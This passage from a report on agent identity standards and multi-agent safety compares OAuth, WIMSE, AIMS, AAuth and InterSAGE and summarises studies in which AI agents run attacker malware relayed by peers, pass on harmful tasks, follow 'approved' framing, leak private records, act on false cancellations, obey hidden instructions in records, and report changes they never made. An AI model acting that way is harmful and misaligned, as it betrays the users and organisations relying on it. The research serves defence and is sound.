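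A company may also run thousands of copies of one agent, some for only a few seconds. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this at IETF 127 in November 2026, in a joint session that examined the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan says engineers haven't always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and a single running copy of it. If Alder's allowlist names only the software, Alder can't block one hijacked copy without blocking them all. A list of individual copies would be out of date as soon as Birch started another.

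*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that a company hosting many agents vouch for them. The company would give each agent a permanent identifier that it never reassigns, and would have a separate signing identity for each customer. A token server would need to decide only once whether to trust a signing identity, and could then accept the agents the company vouches for with it. Carleton works at Anthropic, which sells AI agents, and submitted the draft in August 2026.

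### AIMS: a guide to combining existing standards

The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is a plan for using these standards together and defines no new protocol. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) assigns each agent exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier. The agent uses its workload credential to log in to an OAuth server, and the resulting token identifies both the agent and any user it acts for. A receiver must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request.

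Some of AIMS's advice is stricter than A2A's. A2A lists API keys among its login schemes, while AIMS calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" because they work for anyone who holds them and don't identify the agent. AIMS also calls it an antipattern for a tool to forward an agent's token to another service, and says the tool can exchange the token for a new one instead.

The language model must never have access to credentials, because a hidden instruction in a message could cause it to reveal them. In Birch's case, the model would output a request to contact Alder, and ordinary software would attach the token.

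Under AIMS, a person's approval in a chat window is also not enough to authorize an action. If the shipping manager clicks "yes" when Birch's agent asks to move an order, the agent must still get authorization from the token server, which may contact the manager separately, for instance through an app on their phone.

When receivers are warned that someone has withdrawn a permission, they must stop using stored tokens and decisions that depend on that permission. Every company must also keep a log that reveals tampering. Each entry must record the agent, the user if there is one, the requested action, the decision and the time. Alder and Birch could then compare logs if a delivery went missing.

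AIMS leaves out two difficult parts of the decision. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect somebody to turn it into specific permissions before the agent requests a token, but they don't say how. If the manager asks Birch's agent to keep the parts safe, the agent might need permission to move one delivery or to cancel all of them. AIMS also leaves each company to write its own policy, so Alder has to decide for itself which requests to accept.

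Engineers generally welcomed the draft at a meeting in June, according to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). But Yaron Sheffer said it felt "more like shopping list of standards" and wanted it to clarify whether WIMSE could work without OAuth. Another participant asked for more on chains of several agents.

The WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` replaced it on 9 September 2026. As a working group document, AIMS has more standing than an individual draft, but it isn't yet a standard.

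### Two drafts called AAuth

Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, designed one, a new protocol for agents. The agent signs each web request with its own key, and the receiver gets the matching public key from the agent provider's domain. If a request needs someone's permission, the agent also presents a token tied to its key, so a stolen token can't be used without the key. Alder would verify the signature and the token but still need to know which domain belongs to Birch.

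The AAuth draft by Jonathan Rosenberg and Patrick White extends OAuth to people who reach an agent by phone or text message and so can't log in through a browser. The agent collects details such as a name and date of birth during the conversation, then exchanges them for an access token. The language model could invent or confuse these details and obtain a token for the wrong person, so the token server has to check them against its own records. The service that receives the token verifies it in the usual way.

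Two proposals are called AAuth, and both entered the IETF as individual drafts. A company that says it supports AAuth should specify which one it means. Rosenberg and White's proposal would help an agent that answers calls from Birch's customers more than it would help Alder.

### Credentials that describe more of the agent

The OpenID Foundation published a white paper on AI and identity in October 2025. In comments to NIST the following March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between the detailed answers people expect from identity systems and the systems companies have installed. Its proposals for agents use tokens that identify both the user and the agent, so Alder would verify such a token much as it would verify an exchanged token. The Foundation's older standards, including Shared Signals, already form part of AIMS.

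KYA-OS (KYA stands for "know your agent") is a project at the Decentralized Identity Foundation. It grew out of work by Vouched, which sells a service for verifying agents. KYA-OS uses decentralised identifiers and signed credentials in which a person or company states what an agent may do for them. Alder would verify the credential, look up the signer's key and check that nobody had revoked it. As with other uses of decentralised identifiers, Alder would still need someone it trusts to confirm that a key belongs to Birch.

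*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of these proposals, describes an identity card with separate signed evidence of who developed the agent, which code package it runs, who operates it and where it runs. An intruder who took over Birch's servers couldn't use Birch's credentials to make a different program look like the original developer's work, but might still be able to send harmful requests through the genuine program.

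Skills on an InterSAGE card need evidence too. The company that supplied a skill or tool signs a credential for it that is valid only for that agent. Before dealing with the agent, Alder would check each signature and confirm that the skill doesn't need more permissions than the agent has. Alder would have to look up keys for the developer, the operator and every skill supplier, so more lookups could fail or return stale answers.

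InterSAGE also builds permission limits into the credentials. The developer sets the outer limit, and each later stage, down to the running agent, can only narrow it. A mistake in Birch's policy software therefore couldn't give the agent more authority than an earlier stage had signed for. The agent also signs a record of every action, using a key stored where the agent itself can't reach it.

InterSAGE is still at the research stage. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave cryptographic proofs, performance tests and experience of real use to later publications. They compared InterSAGE with more than 50 other efforts and found that none of the others combined all four of its layers. The comparison covers the design's intended scope and does not test whether it works.

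| Proposal | What Alder's agent verifies | What it must look up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | A token naming the user and the current agent | The token server's key | Finished standard since 2020 |
| SPIFFE | A short-lived credential for the running program | Keys for the sender's trust domain | In production use |
| WIMSE | An identity token and a proof for each request | Keys for the sender's trust domain | Group drafts; no finished standard by September |
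| AIMS | A workload credential and an OAuth token | Keys for both, plus any warnings of revocation | Group draft since September |
| AAuth (Hardt) | A signature on each request, plus a token if needed | The agent provider's published key | Proposed as an individual draft |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | An OAuth token | The token server's key | Proposed as an individual draft |
| OpenID Foundation's agent work | A token naming the user and the agent | The token server's key | White paper and comments; older standards in use |
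| KYA-OS | A signed grant of authority | The signer's key and the revocation record | Project at the Decentralized Identity Foundation |
| InterSAGE | Four kinds of evidence about the agent, plus its skills | Keys for the developer, operator and suppliers | Research design |

### Do April's verdicts still hold?

In a survey completed on 28 April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and guidance documents and found that none covered an agent's identity from its creation to its removal. Several of the proposals have changed since then.

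| Subject | Verdict in April | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Available, but for identity only | Still true of SPIFFE; WIMSE's own documents remain unfinished |
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial; doesn't handle several hand-offs | Work continues on drafts for crossing company boundaries |
| A2A | Partial; gaps in token lifetimes, permissions and consent | Operators still have to fill these gaps |
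| AIMS | Partial; an individual draft with security sections still to write | WIMSE has adopted it, and the July version has a security section |
| OpenID Foundation's agent work | Partial; people can't approve requests fast enough | A new draft improves approvals during a task, but not the number of them |
| NIST's agent project | Directional; no guidance on implementation | Two posts on agents, with further publications planned |

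The survey's verdict on AIMS needs the most revision, though the new security section in AIMS is short and mainly refers readers to the standards it uses. The survey's "available" rating for WIMSE was probably generous even in April. The survey overstates the gap in OAuth when it calls chains of several agents "completely unaddressed", because RFC 8693 already has a format for recording them. But its broader criticism still holds, since that format doesn't let Alder verify each step.

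The survey also describes five gaps as unlikely to be closed by more engineering alone. The most important one for Alder is the lack of a way to check that an action matches what the person meant. Another is accountability when agents repeatedly delegate a task. The others concern whether an agent is still the one that somebody approved, how to see and enforce the rules that govern it, and whether companies can keep such a system running. No proposal since April seems to have closed any of these gaps, although Hardt's AAuth, KYA-OS and InterSAGE each address some of the technical problems behind them.

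*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an August post from NIST, draws on more than 600 formal responses to the agency's February concept paper. It concludes that companies can already use short-lived, narrowly limited credentials, but that the underlying standards still need development. According to the post, consumers' agents are harder to deal with than those inside a company because a website may be unable to tell an agent from the person whose password it uses.

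The post also warns against asking people to approve too many actions, because they start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST (2026) followed the post on 15 September with final guidelines on protecting access tokens, which apply to more than just agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, covers principles for designing these systems. NIST's project still excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

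The IETF is considering more work on delegation, and IETF 127 included an exploratory session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). Flanagan, who attended the meetings, suspects that deciding when to use these mechanisms and what information to send will be at least as hard as developing them.

### Do agents need new protocols?

Lombardo argues in *Assembly Required* that the industry has "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. New proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and other standards that companies already use on a huge scale. Engineers know the weaknesses of the older standards, and each new format creates work for every company that has to accept it. Lombardo, who works at AWS and helped write AIMS, also accepts that some pieces are missing, including a good way to request approval in the middle of a task. Several AIMS authors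 have proposed a separate draft for this.

Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' software log in with workload credentials instead of fixed API keys. But this is the simpler case, in which a customer's program connects to a supplier it has already chosen. It doesn't show that authority can pass safely from Birch through Cedar to Alder.

Some of the tools are also unfinished. Of the 40 documents that the July version of AIMS lists as essential references, 11 were themselves IETF drafts, including the ones for carrying authority between companies.

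Zou and colleagues think agents need a new layer of trust alongside the existing protocols. They argue that OAuth assumes a person authorizes an application, whereas when two agents interact, both parties may be software and each needs to verify the other. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung similarly want an identity system for agents designed from first principles. A contributor from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, adds in a comment on NIST's August post that every company in a chain brings its own administrators, keys and policies. Alder would have to rely on all of them.

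A program can already obtain an OAuth token in its own name, and mutual TLS lets both sides verify each other, so the claim that OAuth needs a person is too strong. The case for limits that the receiver can check is stronger. With token exchange, Alder has to trust Cedar's server to have narrowed the permissions correctly. If Birch had signed the original limits and Alder could see them, a mistake at Cedar couldn't make Alder exceed them. Signed limits may not require a new protocol, since they could be added to OAuth, but Alder would still have to confirm Birch's key.

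AIMS has authors from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and several of these companies sell identity systems built on the standards it recommends. Vouched and Hushmesh stand to gain if companies decide that those systems aren't enough. This doesn't make either side wrong, but working tests between competing products deserve more weight than any vendor's account of whether those systems are enough. There seem to be no published results from such a test on a chain of agents at three companies.

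If Alder and Birch deal with each other directly, the existing standards are probably enough. Birch's agent can use mutual TLS with a short-lived certificate and present a token that names the shipping manager. When a request comes through Cedar, Alder could also require a statement signed by Birch that names the order, the destination and Cedar. Alder could then refuse requests that have passed through anyone else. The two companies would have to agree on the format themselves. Birch would have to sign a new statement for each job, but Alder would no longer rely on Cedar to report what the manager wanted.

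## Do models refuse bad goals from peers, and what do checks in code add?

Alder can use Birch's signature to confirm who wants a delivery moved, but Birch's agent can sign a harmful request as easily as a proper one. To catch harmful requests, Alder relies on its own agent's language model and on any limits Alder has written in ordinary code.

### Do models trust a peer more than a user?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether 18 models would run a malicious program that let an attacker take over the computer. The order came from the user, a document the agent looked up, or another agent.

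| Source of the order | Models that ran the program |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Llama 4 resisted the order to run the program whether it came from the user or the document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted it when it came from the document. All three ran the program when another agent passed on the order.

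These percentages count a model as vulnerable if it ran the program at least once in up to 18 attempts, so they don't show how often a model obeys. The results for users and peers differ by only one model. Both agents belonged to one system, and the second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent. Alder would give its agent different instructions for dealing with another company.

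The same study found that a narrow tool can protect an agent even when its model does not. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections. When the order came from another agent, none of the three ran the program, because they took only the network address from the message. With a tool that had broader options, all three models ran the program again.

Research on opinions is mixed on whether models favour other AIs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models went along with a majority in 13.3% of cases when they knew nothing about its members, and in 17.4% when the members were other AIs. But *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that, on moral questions, models gave more weight to a view attributed to the user than to the same view attributed to another AI.

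An agent's role may matter more than whether the sender is an AI. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents given a lower status than the sender complied with more unsafe requests. Alder should therefore avoid describing its agent as an assistant to Birch's.

### How role and wording change the answer

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 49 harmful tasks. They gave each task to a single agent, then to the first of two agents running the same model. That first agent could refuse the task, remove the harmful part, or pass it on intact to the second.

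| Model | Single agent complied in full | First agent passed on the harm | Second agent did all it was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 31% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 2% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 6% | 4% |

The last column may include harmless work, because it counts any instruction the second agent completed, even if the first agent had removed the harm. Ying and colleagues think the first agents often removed too little of the harm, but the figures don't show whether this is true for GPT-5 or Gemini.

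DeepSeek's increase is more certain. Its second agent completed 38 of the 49 tasks, and its first agent had removed the harm from only 12. Even if the second agent completed all 12 of those, the other 26 it completed were harmful. That is 53% of all tasks, compared with 31% for the single agent.

When the second agent had tools, it made harmful tool calls in 65% of tasks with DeepSeek, 35% with GPT-5 and Gemini, and none with Claude. The single agents had no tools, so these figures don't show how much the second agent added.

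Extra instructions had unpredictable effects. A warning that the first agent would be held responsible cut DeepSeek's figure from 78% to 22%, but GPT-5's rose from 37% to 53%. A safety instruction to the second agent cut DeepSeek's figure to 67% and left GPT-5's almost unchanged.

Some of what looks like trust in peers may be a response to how a request is worded. A thief could ask Alder to "send Birch's parts to my yard" or, for the same theft, to "update the delivery address under ticket 2847". In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared blunt harmful requests with versions that looked like routine office work. Even with no second agent involved, the routine wording raised compliance by 16 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 24 for DeepSeek, though it hardly changed compliance for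 Claude Haiku 4.5.

Liu and colleagues also tested instructions that tell a model another agent has "validated and approved" the task. Replacing this statement with an instruction to evaluate the task independently cut compliance from 60% to 13% for the GPT model and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. The exact rates are uncertain because different judge models scored the same answers differently. All the requests were harmful, so the test doesn't show how many legitimate requests a more sceptical agent would refuse. Still, Alder shouldn't tell its model that a request is approved just because Birch's signature is valid.

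### When a bad request looks reasonable

A harmful request from a business partner would probably look more like ordinary work than an order to run malware. In the two-week trial described earlier, Shapira and colleagues also found that agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, refusing only requests that looked plainly suspicious. One agent complied by disclosing 124 email records.

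Stronger models don't necessarily solve this problem. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave 16 models ordinary tasks, then added a message from someone other than the user asking for a change, such as a different password from the one the user had chosen. These messages made the agents fail 42.2% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. The strongest group of models failed 55% of theirs. The senders were mostly people the user knew, not peer agents, but Alder's agent faces a similar problem when Birch tries to change something that only Alder may decide.

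A peer can also give a false reason for a request. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had agents arrange meetings for different people. One agent falsely told another that an existing appointment had been cancelled, and some agents then dropped the appointment, even after noting that nobody had confirmed the cancellation. This happened when every agent used GPT-5.4 and, less often, when one used Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5.4, because the researchers had refined the attack using the group that ran only that model.

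The models refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on false statements that their own users had presented as facts. An honest agent at Birch could mislead Alder in the same way. If Birch's agent says a warehouse has closed, Alder's agent should check Alder's own records before it moves anything.

Another agent can also get private information by giving a plausible reason for needing it. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested conversations about travel, property or insurance between a personal assistant and an outside company's agent. It used 12 invented users and gave the assistant access to records such as emails, calendars and bank transactions. The outside agent worked its attacks into the conversation over several messages.

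In 611 of the 864 attacks, the outside agent sought private information, and in the other 253 it tried to make the assistant act against the user's wishes. For example, a user asks the assistant to fit house viewings around existing appointments, and the outside agent suggests cancelling a medical consultation to reduce stress.

Across seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the privacy attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases and the other attacks in 2% to 60%. More capable models completed more of their tasks but also leaked more.

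The privacy test is demanding because, in about a third of those attacks, the assistant had good reason to share some information but was supposed to leave out details. For instance, it could say that the user needed a guest room, but not who would visit or how often. Gomaa and colleagues also classed 61% of the 253 other attacks as upselling, which can be hard to tell from ordinary sales advice. The 2% result means that at least one model resisted nearly all attempts to make it act against the user. The study didn't test the same requests from a user, so it can't show whether the models trusted the outside agent more.

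The security company Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that an agent's trusted peer can slip extra requests into their conversation, though the company had not seen this in real use.

### One request between two organisations

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the design described earlier in which each company issues its own certificates, tests what code can add to a model's judgement. The researchers simulated eight organisations with agents for university offices such as admissions and student records. In one attack, an agent at one organisation tells a second organisation to mark a student as graduated in its own records, although nobody has authorised the change.

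In the full design, the request goes through five layers at the second organisation:

1. **Identity.** The first organisation's agent signs the request. The second verifies the signature and refuses requests from anyone without a key.
2. **Trust.** The second organisation checks the certificate's issuer and expiry date, and that it hasn't revoked the first organisation.
3. **Attestation.** Before the second organisation's agent answers, software compares its model, tools and standing instructions with the approved versions.
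4. **Policy.** When the agent tries to change the student's record, software checks where the request started. Outside organisations may read records but not change them, so it blocks the change.
5. **Log.** Software signs an entry for each database action it allows. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so later edits are detectable.

The graduation request passes the first three layers because the sender is genuine and the agent is running its approved software. In a demonstration without any of the layers, an agent using GPT-4o-mini saved the change and reported success. With the layers on, the policy check blocked the change without needing to verify whether the student had graduated.

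### Which checks stopped which attacks?

The researchers tested 14 attacks, each with five wordings on five models, and repeated every combination three times, for up to 75 trials per attack. They added the four blocking layers one at a time, and a panel of five judge models voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all four layers | Layer meant to stop it |
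|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Impostor uses a stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Sender uses an expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| One organisation's authority vouches for another's agent | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Compromised partner supplies harmful content | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
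| Someone replaces one of its tools | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Someone changes its standing instructions | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Sender resubmits a completed transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Organisation orders a change to another's records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Employee requests a bulk export of private records | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| Compromised agent seeks another office's data | 44% | 67% | None |
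| A record contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% | None |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% | None, but the log flags it |

The layers raised the average share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The agents completed 82 of 90 normal tasks without the layers (91%) and 83 with them (92%). The checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request, far less than a language model needs to answer.

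The identity layer stopped every outsider without credentials, and the certificate checks stopped every impostor. Attestation was the only defence against a replaced model, because the substitute did the work and nothing in the conversation showed that the model had changed.

The first three layers stopped 16% of unauthorised changes, and adding the policy layer raised that to 71%. It fell short of 100% because the rule applies only when an agent uses the database's write tool. If agents have no other way to change a record, some of the remaining 29% may be runs in which an agent claimed to have made the change but hadn't. The rule against repeated transactions has a more serious gap, because it depends on a transaction number that some models leave out.

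None of the layers addressed prompt injection, in which a record contains hidden instructions. In this attack, a genuine sender's request reaches an approved agent, but the agent then reads text that an attacker has planted. Two models never resisted the attack, and another resisted it 93% of the time.

Combining data from two offices is also hard to block, because an honest adviser may need both. A person can review these requests, which are flagged in the log, but only after the data has been released.

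Some changes in the table are probably due to chance. The share of bulk exports that were stopped fell from 96% to 81%, although no layer made bulk exports easier. The researchers treat unexplained swings of 10 to 25 percentage points as noise. By that standard, the apparent improvement against the compromised agent would also be noise.

### How far do these results apply?

The 84% depends on which attacks the researchers chose. They tested the expired certificate, the wrongly issued certificate and the changed instructions only without defences and with the layer meant to stop each one. They inferred the other values from how the checks work. Without these three attacks, the average rises from 40% to 80%.

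The five models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all older or smaller than the best models of 2026. Current models might stop more or fewer attacks on their own. Some of the early runs may also have included empty replies, which makes the starting figures less reliable. The results for the code checks should carry over better to other models, because code can detect a missing signature whichever model the agent uses.

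The simulation also didn't test one company verifying another's signature over a network, which Alder needs. All the organisations ran in one process, and the identity, trust and attestation checks ran only once, where a request first entered the simulation. In the graduation case, they ran at the first organisation, and the second checked only that it had not revoked the first before applying its policy.

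As in the 1992 design by Lampson and colleagues, attestation also relies on the agent's computer to report truthfully.

Four of the five judges were also tested models, so some models graded their own behaviour. The judges agreed on 96% of votes, so one biased judge is unlikely to have changed many results. They could still have shared the same mistakes.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

A fixed rule gives the same answer however politely or persistently a peer asks. Alder can read the rule, test it and know it will still apply if the model changes. A model's behaviour is harder to predict because small changes in instructions can affect it. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made no harmful tool calls in 49 tasks, could have a true rate of up to about 6% that is statistically compatible with that result, and an attacker can try many times.

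But a rule can't stop a harmful request that its author didn't foresee, and it may block useful ones. The ATI experiment provides little evidence about the second problem. Its policy refused every change to another organisation's records, yet the agents still completed most runs of all six normal tasks, so those tasks can't have required such a change. Birch's delivery requests do require changes to another organisation's records.

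The narrower rule suggested earlier, which covers moves between Alder's own warehouses, would allow most of those requests. A model with access to the production schedule might then catch a move that the rule permits but that would disrupt production. Models can also recognise some abuses without a specific rule, as they did with most of the bulk exports.

The safest arrangement is probably for code to set the limits and the model to be stricter within them. The model could refuse a permitted request or refer it to a person, but could never approve one the code blocked. If Birch's agent asks Alder to send parts to an unfamiliar yard, the code refuses because the yard isn't on the list. If the agent asks to move tomorrow's parts to Alder's second warehouse, the code allows it, but the model should object. If the model misses the problem, the factory may lose a day, but Alder still has the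 parts.

This arrangement also limits the damage from hidden instructions, even when neither the code nor the model detects them. It works only if the limits cover everything the agent can do. An agent that can't redirect a delivery might still email Alder's customer list to a stranger, so Alder needs rules for reading and sending information as well as for moving goods.

Alder should also test its own agent with false requests, using the same model, instructions and tools as in real work. The tests should include proper requests too, since an agent that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of false ones. Alder should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because either change can alter which requests the agent refuses.
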